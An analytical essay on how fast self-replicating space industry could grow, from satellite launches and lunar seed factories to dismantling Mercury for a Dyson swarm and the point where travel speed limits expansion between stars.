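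The example also assumes that the cost of a tonne of satellites stays constant relative to other goods. Today's figures imply that building and launching a satellite costs about $13,000 per kilogram. If mass production and reusable rockets cut that relative cost by a factor of ten, the same share of the economy's spending would produce ten times the tonnage, or 3.3 more doublings.

Launch rules would have to change completely, because at 150 tonnes per Starship, the 3.5 million tonnes in year 6.6 would take about 23,000 flights, 160 times the present American cap. The growth also can't continue indefinitely on Earth. The economy in this example would reach the sunlight limit described earlier, about nine doublings of energy use away, around year 21, when it would be launching about 440 million tonnes a year.

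### When industry would turn towards space

Little direct evidence exists on when hardware's share would start to rise, and most of it concerns data centres. A solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. Forethought estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre on Earth costs $37–43 billion over five years. In orbit it would cost $48 billion if launches cost $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30 billion at $50. The two lower estimates also assume lighter equipment. On these figures, orbit becomes competitive at roughly the launch price Forethought expects when each of Starship's two stages flies ten times.

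Forethought thinks that, without transformative AI, orbit will probably not hold a meaningful share of computing before 2030 but could credibly receive much or even most of the new capacity built in the 2030s. One reader of Forethought's summary corrected the cooling formula, which would raise the estimated cost of computing in orbit by about 1 percent. Another doubted that the solar panels would perform as well in practice as on paper, and the respondent conceded that true failure rates are a significant uncertainty.

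SpaceX is already building a "Gigasat Factory" in Bastrop, Texas, to make thousands of AI satellites. OODA Loop's *To Boldly Go* quotes Musk's February 2026 prediction that a few hundred gigawatts of AI would go into space each year within about five years. On Forethought's slow path, each gigawatt requires about 41,000 tonnes, so 300 gigawatts would weigh about 12 million tonnes. The example above doesn't reach that level until ten years after full automation. Musk's forecast is better evidence that SpaceX wants to expand in space than of how soon it will do so.

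Transformative AI could speed up the move to space or delay it. Forethought speculates that pressure to grow quickly might lead companies to burn oil and gas on Earth first. Binder's figures support this, since the automated economy he models grows faster on fossil fuels than on solar or nuclear power.

The energy needed for launches also favours Earth at first. A Starship burns about 900 tonnes of methane to lift 150 tonnes, or roughly 300 megajoules per kilogram of payload. Solar arrays like Starlink's would produce about 86 watts per kilogram in near-constant sunlight, so they would take about 40 days to generate as much energy as the launch fuel alone contained. That adds little to today's energy payback times of around a year. But Binder's lightweight ground system would generate all the energy used to make it in about ten days, even with storage and 1,000 km of transmission lines. An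 industry with that technology would grow faster by covering deserts first, unless land was scarce or governments restricted its use.

Rivalry could override these calculations if countries wanted military satellites or feared that others would claim the best orbits. Even with a late start, in which hardware's share stayed at 0.16 percent until year 5 and then took 6.6 years to reach 10 percent, launched mass would return to the original path by year 11.6. The total launched by year 16.6 would be only about a tenth lower, because most of that mass would be launched in the last few years.

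## Estimating replication with materials found in space

In the example above, the economy reaches the limits of Earth's sunlight after about two decades, so further growth needs energy and materials from elsewhere. Binder's growth rates don't apply to that stage because they describe industries that already supply one another and have ores, air and water at hand. An industry on the Moon would start from a seed, the initial equipment from which a self-reproducing industry grows, and would have to make or import everything those suppliers provide.

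The Moon never had the flowing water that helped concentrate many of Earth's metals into rich ores. *Lunar Demandite* (2022) notes that the Moon is short of copper, sodium and halogens such as chlorine and fluorine. According to *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to a NASA study of self-copying factories, heating lunar soil to about 1,000°C releases only a thousandth of its weight in gases and water. The factory in that study needs both, because it dissolves soil in acid and casts parts in wet plaster. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues expect ice near the lunar poles to supply the missing hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen.

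Other conditions favour space. The Moon has a natural vacuum, which factories on Earth have to create before they can coat surfaces with metal vapour. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,370 watts per square metre, compared with the 300 to 1,000 that Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself* gives for land in daytime. A collector in a suitable orbit receives it almost continuously, but night on most of the Moon lasts two weeks. Metzger and colleagues estimate that solar panels could run a lunar industry for 70 percent of the month on a high polar peak and 40 percent nearer the equator. In their model, that difference changes the industry's growth more than tenfold.

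*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes supplying power at night with nuclear reactors that use lunar resources. Reactors are hard to reconcile with the paper's preference for simple designs and common minerals. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, put the Moon's uranium concentration at about two parts per million, and a factory would need extra equipment to enrich it.

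### What the designers assumed

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the self-replicating lunar factory from NASA's 1980 summer study. Its 100-tonne seed would use only local materials and aim for complete closure. Closure is the share of its own parts, usually by mass, that a self-reproducing industry can make from local materials. The factory would copy itself in a year, but Freitas and Zachary (1981) call both the seed mass and the copying time trial values. They chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have landed very roughly that much.

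The designers then calculated how fast the machines would have to run to meet the one-year target. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, another appendix, assumes that the seed has a million parts averaging 0.1 kg. To cast them all in a year, a robot would have to shape a mould every 30 seconds, a rate the appendix describes as feasible. Proving that the factory could make all its own parts would probably take tens of thousands of hours of work, according to the same appendix. One year is therefore a design target, and nobody has shown that the factory could meet it.

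A large AI workforce might finish that analysis in days, but a complete parts list still wouldn't show how well the machines would work in lunar dust. Epoch AI suggests stating the number of AI workers, their speed and the machines they control before estimating how long a technology would take.

Freitas and Zachary's growth forecasts also assume that every new machine helps with the next copy as soon as it is ready. This gives an output of about a million tonnes a year by year 10, compared with about 51,000 tonnes if output doubled once a year after a year of setup.

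In 1995, Lackner and Wendt proposed machines that would double every three to six months, but in a desert on Earth rather than in space. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes their design as a colony of robots, 10 to 30 cm in size, that would dig up soil, extract metals and silicon in electric ovens, and build more robots and solar panels. Lackner and Wendt worked out how to separate the ten most common elements in the soil, but did not show that those elements would be enough to make the robots, furnaces and chips.

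*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also places these designs close to a line on which replication time rises with the fourth root of mass. This fit is weak support for any of the designs, because the lunar factory's designers assumed both its mass and its replication time.

Metzger and colleagues start with less equipment and lower closure. They would land 7.7 tonnes of mining, refining and 3D-printing machines, which would build cruder successors 2.5 times as heavy. After six generations, typically two years apart, the industry would make everything it needs. Running at full speed, it would grow to as much as 40,000 tonnes with 41 tonnes of deliveries from Earth. At half speed, it would reach 156 tonnes with 12 tonnes of deliveries.

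These results assume that each printer makes 0.5 kg of parts an hour, whereas commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At 0.10 kg an hour, a generation could take as long as ten years. Metzger and colleagues expect to avoid this delay by printing moulds and casting the parts, which is plausible for simple metal pieces.

Borgue and Hein's probe would mine asteroids and make 47 kg of each 70 kg copy, using chips, solar cells and optics from Earth for the rest. Each copy would need 23 kg of imported parts, only slightly less than the roughly 25 kg that a conventional probe without mining and manufacturing equipment would weigh. The self-copying version costs less to launch only after about 17 copies.

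| Design | Initial mass | Closure | Replication or doubling time | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar factory (Freitas and Gilbreath) | 100 tonnes | 100% intended | 1 year | Mass and time assumed; parts closure not shown |
| Desert robots (Lackner and Wendt) | about 20 kg | not shown in full | 3–6 months | Designed for Earth; composition of the robots not given |
| Growing lunar industry (Metzger and colleagues) | 7.7 tonnes | rises to 100% | 2-year generations, then doubling about every 8 months | Printing speed and robot skill assumed |
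| Asteroid probe (Borgue and Hein) | about 70 kg, plus parts for copies | about 70% | not estimated | Asteroid mining and printing in weightlessness still immature |

Other proposals differ mainly in the size of the seed and how much outside help it receives. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* would launch a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before copying itself. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) aims for an eight-tonne seed with no resupply, although its robots couldn't make their more sophisticated tools. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) keeps people in control and imports the most complicated machinery, which is more plausible but makes growth depend on continued deliveries.

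### Why the last few percent are hard to make

Ellery's *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016) calls near-complete closure of matter, energy and information the most critical issue for self-replication. For materials, the difficulty depends on how much soil a factory must process to obtain each element:

kg of soil per kg of machinery = share of the element in the machinery / (share in the soil × fraction recovered)

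If an element makes up 1 percent of the machinery and 0.1 percent of the soil, and the factory recovers 93 percent of it, each kilogram of machinery requires about 11 kg of soil. A factory that extracts every element from the same soil has to dig enough to supply the scarcest one.

Freitas and Zachary calculate that a factory using all 84 elements common in industry would process about 3,000 kg of soil for each kilogram of machinery. The lunar factory's designers cut the list to 18 elements, which lowers the amount to 45 kg. With either list, the factory could get 90 percent of its material from no more than 14 kg of soil per kilogram of machinery.

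The chemical appendix estimates that extracting all 84 elements would lengthen replication to between 100 and 1,000 years. A projection should therefore take its closure and replication time from the same design. Freitas and Zachary think it may be cheaper for many designs to import the last 5 to 10 percent, which engineers call "vitamin parts".

### How imports limit growth

Let *M* be the mass of the colony, *g* its continuous growth rate and *c* its closure. The colony adds *g* × *M* each year, and a fraction 1 − *c* of that must come from Earth:

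imports per year = (1 − *c*) × *g* × *M*

Imports grow as fast as the colony does. If the colony starts at mass *M*₀ and Earth can deliver at most *S* tonnes a year, imports reach that limit after:

time = (1 / *g*) × ln(*S* / ((1 − *c*) × *g* × *M*₀))

Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one kilogram near the Moon's poles requires four kilograms in low orbit. If every rocket that flew in 2025 had carried cargo for the colony, the year's 2,712 tonnes would have become about 680 tonnes on the Moon.

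With a 100-tonne seed, a one-year doubling time and 90 percent closure, imports start at 7 tonnes a year and reach the limit of 680 tonnes a year after 6.6 years. The colony then weighs 9,800 tonnes and can add only 6,800 tonnes a year, so its growth becomes linear. At 99 percent closure, the colony reaches the limit after 9.9 years, when it weighs 98,000 tonnes, and then grows by 68,000 tonnes a year.

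At that rate, the colony would take nearly 15,000 years to reach a billion tonnes, compared with 23 years if it kept doubling. Even linear growth is optimistic because machines wear out. If a tenth of them failed each year and the colony couldn't reuse their imported parts, it would stop growing at 680,000 tonnes.

The next table gives the years until imports reach the limit for larger delivery capacities.

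| Tonnes Earth can land each year | 90% closure | 99% closure | 99.9% closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 680 (all mass launched in 2025) | 6.6 | 9.9 | 13.3 |
| 5,500 (Starship at its present American launch cap) | 9.6 | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| 875,000 (year 6.6 of the earlier example) | 16.9 | 20.3 | 23.6 |

Landing ten times as much or importing a tenth as much would allow 3.3 more doublings. If launch capacity grows, the colony reaches the limit later and then grows at the same rate as launches. With 90 percent closure and launches that double every three years, a colony that doubled every year would reach the limit after 9.9 years instead of 6.6, and would then double every three years.

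To keep doubling every year on constant deliveries, the colony must halve the imported share of its new machinery with each doubling. Once it weighs a billion tonnes, deliveries of 680 tonnes a year would provide only about one gram per tonne of new machinery.

### Whether chips are light enough to ship

Chips and precision parts could keep closure below 100 percent for a long time. Borgue and Hein point out that printers able to make electronics are heavy, complex and hard to copy. The seed in the NASA study included a chip plant, and Freitas and Merkle give the plant's mass as 7 tonnes. But that estimate dates from 1980, long before today's advanced plants and their specialized suppliers.

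The usual reply is that these parts weigh little. Electronics make up about 5 percent of the mass of Metzger and colleagues' first set of machines, so a colony that imported all of them could still have 95 percent closure. If it made 90 percent of its electronics locally, closure would rise to 99.5 percent. With 680 tonnes of deliveries a year and a one-year doubling time, the colony would then reach the import limit after 10.9 years instead of 7.6.

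Shipping chips from Earth works for the early doublings, but it can't support a very large industry. Metzger and colleagues find that launching even just the computer chips becomes too expensive within a few decades. They would therefore use imported chips to build lithography machines on the Moon, then make less advanced chips there.

A colony may be able to add a chip plant later that would be too heavy for the seed. At 99.9 percent closure, the colony weighs nearly a million tonnes when it reaches the import limit, so 1 percent of its mass would allow nearly 10,000 tonnes of chip-making equipment. It is less clear whether the colony could build and run such a plant without Earth's suppliers. Computers on Earth could do much of the computing for a colony on the Moon, because a signal takes only about 2.5 seconds to go there and back. Colonies farther away would need more computing power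 on site, and so more chips.

### What launch data add to the estimate

Present launch data help show when a seed factory could leave Earth and how large it could be. Landing 100 tonnes on the Moon would require about 400 tonnes in low orbit, or 15 percent of the mass launched in 2025. Three Starships could carry that much at 150 tonnes each. Launching it at Falcon Heavy's advertised price would cost about $600 million, but developing the factory would probably cost far more.

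Like any starting level, the seed's size has little effect once the seed is large enough to work. Making it ten times larger or smaller changes the number of doublings by only 3.3. But some equipment has a minimum size. Freitas and Zachary put the smallest practical acid-processing plant at about one tonne, and their design needs two slightly larger ones.

The date is very uncertain because replication times differ so much between the existing designs. Growing from 100 tonnes to a billion tonnes would take about 6 years with three-month doublings, the fastest rate claimed for the desert robots. It would take more than 230 years with ten-year doublings, the slowest generation in Metzger and colleagues' model.

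Waiting for better rockets would gain little if replication were fast. If launches double every three years, waiting three years allows a seed twice as large, which saves one doubling. A colony started now that doubled every year would complete three doublings in that time.

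## Testing timelines for taking Mercury apart and building a Dyson swarm

A swarm that surrounds the Sun would need far more than a billion tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg describe one that would use half of Mercury, or about 165 billion billion tonnes. They calculate that machines could take the whole planet apart in 31 years and 85 days, and several later estimates start from theirs.

### How the model works

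Machines on Mercury would dig up material and throw it into space with mass drivers, which are long electromagnetic launchers. Factories would turn it into solar collectors orbiting at Mercury's distance from the Sun. The collectors would beam power back to Mercury, where the machines would use it to launch more material. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the following:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
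| Starting collectors, on Mercury's surface | 1 km² |
| Share of captured sunlight that reaches the machines as power | 1/3 |
| Share of that power used for lifting | 1/10 |
| Energy to lift a kilogram off the planet | about 9 MJ |
| Share of the material suitable for collectors | 1/2 |
| Mass of the collectors | 3.92 kg per m² |
| Time to process material and put the collectors in orbit | 5 years |

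The collectors would use half of Mercury's mass. Spread over a sphere as wide as Mercury's orbit, with an area of 4.21 × 10²² m², that mass would form a layer of iron half a millimetre thick, which the paper describes as ample.

Sunlight at that distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so each square metre of collector supplies 300 watts for lifting. In a year, that lifts about 1,050 kg. Half of it is usable, which is enough for 134 m² of new collectors. If *A*(*t*) is the collector area in service after *t* years, the feedback loop is:

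d*A*/d*t* = 134 × *A*(*t* − 5)

This has the same form as the equation for construction lags in automated factories. The steady growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = 134 × e^(−5*g*), which gives 0.98 a year, or a doubling time of 8.5 months. The full swarm has 4.2 × 10¹⁶ times the starting area, so it needs about 55 doublings.

### What the five years mean

If the five years were a doubling time, as some later writers call it, one square kilometre of collectors would double only about six times in 31 years, reaching about 76 square kilometres.

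The five years are a delay between launching material and getting power from it. Armstrong and Sandberg describe them as the time needed to process the material and place the collectors, and their graph shows power rising in five-year cycles that gradually smooth out. A delay produces this pattern because no new collectors are added for five years, and then the collectors from those five years of launches are added over the next five, multiplying the area by about 670.

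The timing of the mass loss also fits an 8.5-month doubling time. Armstrong and Sandberg find that most of Mercury's mass leaves in the last four years. At that doubling time, about 98 percent would leave in those four years, compared with 43 percent if the doubling time were five years. Sandberg later blamed the length of the estimated timeline on a slow transport system.

Solving the equation gives about 36 years to remove the planet, compared with Armstrong and Sandberg's 31. They list their assumptions but not their equations, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The result drops to 31.7 years if all the lifted material becomes collectors and lifting gets easier as the planet shrinks, so they may have treated waste differently. In either case, the last collectors start work five years after the last load leaves Mercury.

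A bigger problem is that the model gives no mass or building time to the equipment for mining, launching material and making collectors. One square kilometre of collectors would power the launch of a million tonnes a year from the first day, so the seed would need a mine and a mass driver able to handle that much, and factories able to turn half of it into collectors.

### Changing the delay and the seed

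The next table gives the years needed to remove Mercury, first if each figure is a processing delay and then if it is the doubling time for the whole industry. The ranges in brackets are for a seed a thousand times larger or smaller. None of these results includes a limit on waste heat.

| Figure used | Doubling time, if the figure is a delay | Years, if it is a delay | Years, if it is a doubling time |
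|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 days | 1.7 (1.4–2.0) | 4.6 (3.8–5.4) |
| 6 months | 6 weeks | 5.9 (4.8–7.1) | 28 (23–33) |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 10 (8–12) | 55 (45–65) |
| 5 years | 8.5 months | 36 (29–43) | 276 (226–326) |

Changing the seed a thousandfold changes the timeline by about a fifth, but mistaking a delay for a doubling time changes it by a factor of three to eight.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, has made two shorter estimates. In one, he treats the five-year delay as a doubling time and suggests that cutting it to six months might reduce the total from 30 years to three. A one-month doubling time would reduce the total to six months. Scaling the total in proportion to the cycle length would be right only if the number of cycles stayed the same, but shorter cycles leave less time to launch material, so more of them are needed. In steady growth, the collectors multiply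 about 140-fold during a five-year delay, 22-fold during a six-month delay and sixfold during a one-month delay. The equation therefore gives totals of 5.9 years for the six-month delay and 1.7 years for the one-month delay.

His other estimate starts with a colony of a million tonnes that doubles every month. Growing by the required factor of 10¹⁴ takes about 47 doublings, or just under four years. This arithmetic is correct for a real doubling time, and the same method gives 23 years if the colony doubles every six months. The two estimates are inconsistent, since a one-month doubling time gives six months in one and four years in the other. The four-year figure is better, although Kokotajlo notes that it ignores limits such as heat.

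The last column of the table is usually the right one for a projection, because the rest of the industry has to grow too. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* shows how much launchers can matter. It models a swarm built around Mars with a growing number of mass drivers. The swarm matches Earth's 2019 energy use within 50 years if at least half its power goes into further growth. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, a swarm would produce that much power in about 11 years.

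If the space industry could match Binder's economy-wide rates, 55 doublings would take about 66 years at his 1.2-year doubling time for present-day methods, or 18 to 37 years at the 4 to 8 months he estimates for cheaper methods. Armstrong and Sandberg's 31 years falls within that faster range only because their assumption of slow transport roughly offsets their assumption of free machinery.

### Whether there is enough energy

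Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in 79 minutes. A complete swarm with Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiencies would need about 40 hours, because only a thirtieth of the captured sunlight goes into lifting material. It could also take apart larger planets. *Ground to Dust* (2025) estimates that taking Earth apart would require a few days of the Sun's output.

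Early critics thought the plan would take too much energy. In 2012 the writer George Dvorsky popularised Armstrong's idea, and the astronomer Phil Plait and the Forbes writer Alex Knapp calculated how long the collectors would take to gather as much energy as dismantling Mercury would use. Their answer was 174 years, according to Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy*. Vice's *Forget Wimpy Plans and NIMBYs* reports that Knapp also calculated a figure of 120 trillion years for the swarm at its earliest stage.

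The 174-year estimate can't be right for a complete swarm. *Why we won't build a Dyson sphere soon* (World of Weird Things, 2012) describes it as the figure for a perfectly efficient shell of satellites. Such a shell would collect Plait's 2 × 10³⁰ joules in about an hour and a half, so the estimate is too long by a factor of a million. The 120-trillion-year estimate is closer for a few square kilometres of panels, but it ignores the feedback loop central to the plan. World of Weird Things raised that objection at the time, though it also considered the plan unworkable.

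If energy were the only limit and there were no delay, the collectors in the equation would double every two days and remove Mercury in three and a half months. Sandberg calculated in 2016 that building a swarm from Earth's material would take a similar time, 78 days, assuming one kilogram per square metre. He added that moving material across the inner solar system naturally takes about a year, so transport would limit growth well before energy did.

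### The limit from waste heat

Getting rid of heat is much harder. thequantummilkman's *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that near the end of the project, a large share of the Sun's output would go to one small planet. To stay at a steady temperature, Mercury has to radiate all the heat it receives. If the Sun's full output ended up as heat there, the surface would reach about 97,000 K. The rock and metal in Mercury melt at around 2,000 K, and even the most heat-resistant known material melts at about 4,000 K.

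A hot surface radiates *σT*⁴ watts per square metre, where *T* is its temperature in kelvins and *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Mercury's surface is about 7.5 × 10¹³ m², so it can radiate 4.2 × 10¹⁸ watts at 1,000 K and 16 times as much at 2,000 K. If *h* is the heat left on the planet for each joule of lifting energy, then:

time = *h* × 1.8 × 10³⁰ / (*σ* × surface area × *T*⁴)

The results that follow are new calculations, not figures from the published debate. If heat equal to 10 percent of the lifting energy stays on Mercury and the surface is at 1,000 K, the job takes:

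0.1 × 1.8 × 10³⁰ J / 4.2 × 10¹⁸ W = 4.2 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 1,300 years

With 1 percent and 2,000 K, it takes 8.4 years.

Both results are too short because Mercury's surface shrinks as the planet is taken apart. The surface area and the energy needed to lift a kilogram both fall with the square of the radius, so the two effects cancel and machines can launch the same tonnage every year. That tonnage depends on the 9 MJ needed per kilogram at the start, but both results used the 5.5 MJ average. Correcting for this makes every result two-thirds longer, as in the next table.

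| Heat left on Mercury per joule of lifting | Years at 1,000 K | Years at 2,000 K | Years at 3,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 joules | 200,000 | 13,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 joule | 22,000 | 1,400 | 280 |
| 0.1 joule | 2,200 | 140 | 28 |
| 0.01 joule | 220 | 14 | 2.8 |

The top row follows from Armstrong and Sandberg's energy budget if all the work happens on Mercury, since nine-tenths of the power goes into processing or losses. They also imagine factories in orbit, which would keep most of the resulting heat away from the planet. Assuming one joule of heat per joule of lifting, thequantummilkman concludes that the work would take decades to millennia longer than 31 years.

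The bottom row would require power receivers, cables, mining machines and mass drivers that together waste no more than about 1 percent of the energy they handle, while working on ground close to its melting point. A 10 percent loss is a more reasonable target, but it would still be hard to achieve.

### Replies to the heat problem

One critic argued that the plan breaks the second law of thermodynamics, because mirrors can't focus sunlight onto Mercury to make it hotter than the Sun. Sandberg replied that the collectors would first turn sunlight into electricity or microwaves. He is correct, since electricity can heat a furnace to any temperature and the swarm would release waste heat elsewhere while generating it. But his reply doesn't explain how to cool the machines on Mercury that receive the power, and Sandberg accepts that removing heat is far from trivial.

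Storing the heat inside the planet wouldn't help for long. thequantummilkman calculates that the Sun's full output would warm the whole of Mercury by more than 1 K a second and melt it within hours, even if the heat spread evenly. Heat would actually move through the rock far too slowly to spread evenly in that time.

Large radiators in orbit are more promising. To finish in 14 years with 10 percent waste heat at 1,000 K, the project would need radiators with about 160 times Mercury's surface area, which is less than a millionth of the swarm's area. Carrying the heat up to them is the hard part. One suggestion is to launch capsules of hot coolant along with the cargo and return them cold, which would add to the mass the launchers handle. Cool rock from near the surface could also carry away some heat as it left, but deeper rock would already be hot.

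thequantummilkman also considers spinning the planet apart by shining light on one side. Using the Sun's whole output, the equator would reach escape velocity in about 11 years. But that would take a finished swarm, so it can't help to build the first one.

### When heat overtakes replication

An industry that grows exponentially until the planet is gone removes most of the mass in the last few doublings. Heat limits the removal rate during those doublings if the doubling time is shorter than 0.69 times the figure in the heat table. This threshold is about ten years at 1 percent and 2,000 K, and about 1,500 years at 10 percent and 1,000 K. Every replication time in this debate is therefore short enough for heat to slow the removal of a whole planet.

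Heat doesn't always account for most of the total time, however. At 1 percent and 2,000 K, machines would reach the heat limit after about 44 doublings and then spend 14 years launching material at a constant rate. The constant phase would take longer than the growth phase only if the doubling time were shorter than about four months. Below that, faster replication saves little time. Cutting the processing delay from five years to one month would shorten the project from 46 years to 15, whereas the equation without heat gives a reduction from 36 years to 1.7.

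At 10 percent and 1,000 K, replication time hardly affects the timeline for the whole planet, because the constant phase lasts more than two thousand years and the growth before it takes only a few decades.

### How little of the planet a swarm needs

A useful swarm would need only part of Mercury. Even at Armstrong and Sandberg's collector mass, a thousandth of the swarm would supply about 7 billion times the world's current energy use. With 10 percent waste heat at 1,000 K, Mercury could provide the material in a little over two years once the machines reached the heat limit. This partial swarm would be ten doublings short of a complete one.

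Lighter collectors would reduce the mass much further. Estimates of a complete swarm's mass vary enormously. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) attributes a canonical mass of about one Jupiter to Dyson, but also gives a minimum of about 0.8 grams per square metre. At that minimum, a complete swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun would need only 2 × 10²⁰ kg, less than a thousandth of Mercury's mass.

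The minimum exists because sunlight pushes on whatever it hits. According to *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026), the push on a reflector balances the Sun's gravity at about 1.5 grams per square metre. A sheet this light can hover without orbiting, and a lighter one would drift away unless something held it down. Sandberg now prefers designs of this kind, with foil mirrors and engines that run on solar heat. He expects them to cut the material needed by orders of magnitude and leave Mercury "safe".

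The next table gives the share of Mercury that machines would have to lift to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance, still assuming that half the material is waste. The times are for lifting at the heat limit and exclude the growth phase.

| Collector mass per m² | Share of Mercury | 10% heat, 1,000 K | 1% heat, 2,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.92 kg (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 100% | 2,200 years | 14 years |
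| 100 g (Binder's plastic solar film) | 2.6% | 57 years | 4 months |
| 10 g | 0.26% | 6 years | 2 weeks |
| 1.5 g (reflector balanced by sunlight) | 0.04% | 10 months | 2 days |

Heat is not a serious obstacle to building the lightest swarm. An industry that doubled every year could lift about 0.06 percent of Mercury, more than the whole swarm would need, before reaching even the stricter heat limit. Heat would slow the work only if the doubling time were under about seven months, and even then it would add less than a year.

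Lighter collectors also speed up growth, because each launched tonne makes more of them. If Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors weighed 1.5 grams per square metre and nothing else changed, the machines would launch enough for the full swarm in about 12 years. Most of that time would be spent waiting for collectors to arrive.

Complete collectors probably could not be so light, since mirrors produce no power without something to absorb the light and turn it into work. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) argues that an absorber must be at least a few wavelengths thick and treats ten micrometres as an absolute minimum. At the density of water, that is 10 grams per square metre. Mirrors can be thinner, so a swarm made mostly of mirrors might average less, but cables, engines and radiators would add mass. For a projection, 10 to 100 grams per square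 metre is a safer assumption than 1.5.

### Building from asteroids instead

The asteroid belt weighs about 2.4 × 10²¹ kg, or 0.7 percent of Mercury, which is far too little for thick collectors. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures* calculates that a swarm one millimetre thick could be built from the belt only if it lay within 0.09 times Earth's distance from the Sun, where it would reach 1,000 K. If half the material is again wasted, a swarm at Mercury's distance would take about a third of the belt at 10 grams per square metre and about 5 percent at 1.5 grams. The few largest asteroids would be enough for the lighter swarm.

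Asteroids have little gravity to overcome, and spreading the work over thousands of them would make heat easier to radiate. But sunlight there is about fifty times weaker than at Mercury, so the first factories would need much larger collectors. Finished parts would take about a year to reach Mercury's distance on a fuel-efficient path. Even with that delay, a swarm of lightweight collectors would capture enough energy to double several times a year, so the time needed to copy the mines and factories would probably limit growth.

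Sandberg is now mainly concerned with planning rather than energy or heat. He wants a model of how many of each machine to build at each moment, the same problem that slows the first doublings of Binder's automated economy.

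## Finding when travel speed replaces replication as the limit

Once a swarm captures nearly all of the Sun's light, an industry that runs on starlight can double again only by reaching another star. Going from one star to the roughly 400 billion in the galaxy takes 39 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take 39 years, but light takes about 75,000 years to travel from the Sun to the far edge of the galaxy.

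### Cubic growth and the crossover

If ships leave the Sun in every direction at speed *v*, then after *t* years they have reached a sphere with this volume:

volume = (4/3) × π × *v*³ × *t*³

Dividing the volume's yearly increase by the volume itself gives a growth rate of 3/*t*. An industry with doubling time *T* grows at ln 2 / *T*. The two rates are equal when:

*t* = 3*T* / ln 2 = 4.3 × *T*

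After about 4.3 doubling times, the volume within reach grows more slowly, in percentage terms, than the industry could. This time doesn't depend on the ships' speed. Ships that are twice as fast reach eight times the volume by any given date, but in any given year that volume grows by the same percentage at either speed.

If industry doubles every year, travel speed becomes the limit 4.3 years after departure, when a ship at half the speed of light is only halfway to the nearest star. If industry doubles every five years, this happens after 22 years. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) uses a density of 0.004 solar systems per cubic light year, at which ships at half light speed would have reached about 20 stars by then. Each further doubling of the volume within reach takes 26 percent of the time already elapsed, so a doubling that starts 100 years after departure takes 26 years, and one that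 starts after 1,000 years takes 260.

The crossover is based on growth rates, so an industry with unused resources could keep its old pace a little past that point. If it had used only a thousandth of the resources its ships had reached, it could double about ten more times before travel limited its growth.

The galaxy's shape slows growth further. *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow, 2012) treats the galaxy as a disc 1,000 light years thick. Once ships have spread through the full thickness, the volume they have reached grows only with the square of time, so its proportional growth rate is 2/*t*.

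### How stops slow the frontier

Ships that settle the galaxy in hops also have to stop and build their successors. If each hop covers *d* light years at speed *v* and each stop lasts *τ* years, then:

frontier speed = *d* / (*d*/*v* + *τ*)

At half the speed of light (0.5*c*), a 5-light-year hop takes ten years. With a one-year stop, the frontier advances 5 light years every 11 years, an average of 0.45*c*. With a 31-year stop, which is Armstrong and Sandberg's time for taking Mercury apart, it advances 5 light years every 41 years, an average of 0.12*c*. A stop of 31 years is probably too long, because a colony wouldn't need a complete swarm to launch a few probes.

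The next table gives the frontier's speed as a percentage of the ships' speed.

| Hop | Ship speed | Travel time | 1-year stop | 31-year stop | 1,000-year stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 light years | 0.5*c* | 10 years | 91% | 24% | 1% |
| 5 light years | 0.01*c* | 500 years | 99.8% | 94% | 33% |
| 100 light years | 0.5*c* | 200 years | 99.5% | 87% | 17% |
| 1 million light years | 0.5*c* | 2 million years | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

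Replication time matters most for fast ships making short hops. It has almost no effect between galaxies, which are typically millions of light years apart. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, likewise expects the average speed over such distances to be close to the top speed.

Colonies could also choose how long to stop. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models many independent colonies competing for unclaimed stars, where the first to arrive at a star keeps it. Over time, the colonies with the highest sustainable average speed come to dominate the frontier. They stop just long enough to launch enough probes that, on average, one survives to found another colony. Stopping longer would let rivals overtake them, and their line would die out if they launched fewer probes.

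### Models of probes crossing the galaxy

Barlow assumes probes that travel at 0.01*c*, hop up to 100 light years and stop for 1,000 years. The frontier moves at 10/11 of the probes' speed and crosses the galaxy in about 10 million years. Cutting the stop to one year would make the frontier only 10 percent faster, while raising the probes' speed to 0.1*c* would make it 5.5 times as fast.

Stops this long come from old designs. In 1980, Robert Freitas described a self-copying probe whose factory would make one new probe every 500 years. The factory would spend most of that time accumulating fuel, according to Armstrong and Sandberg, so faster manufacturing alone might not shorten it much.

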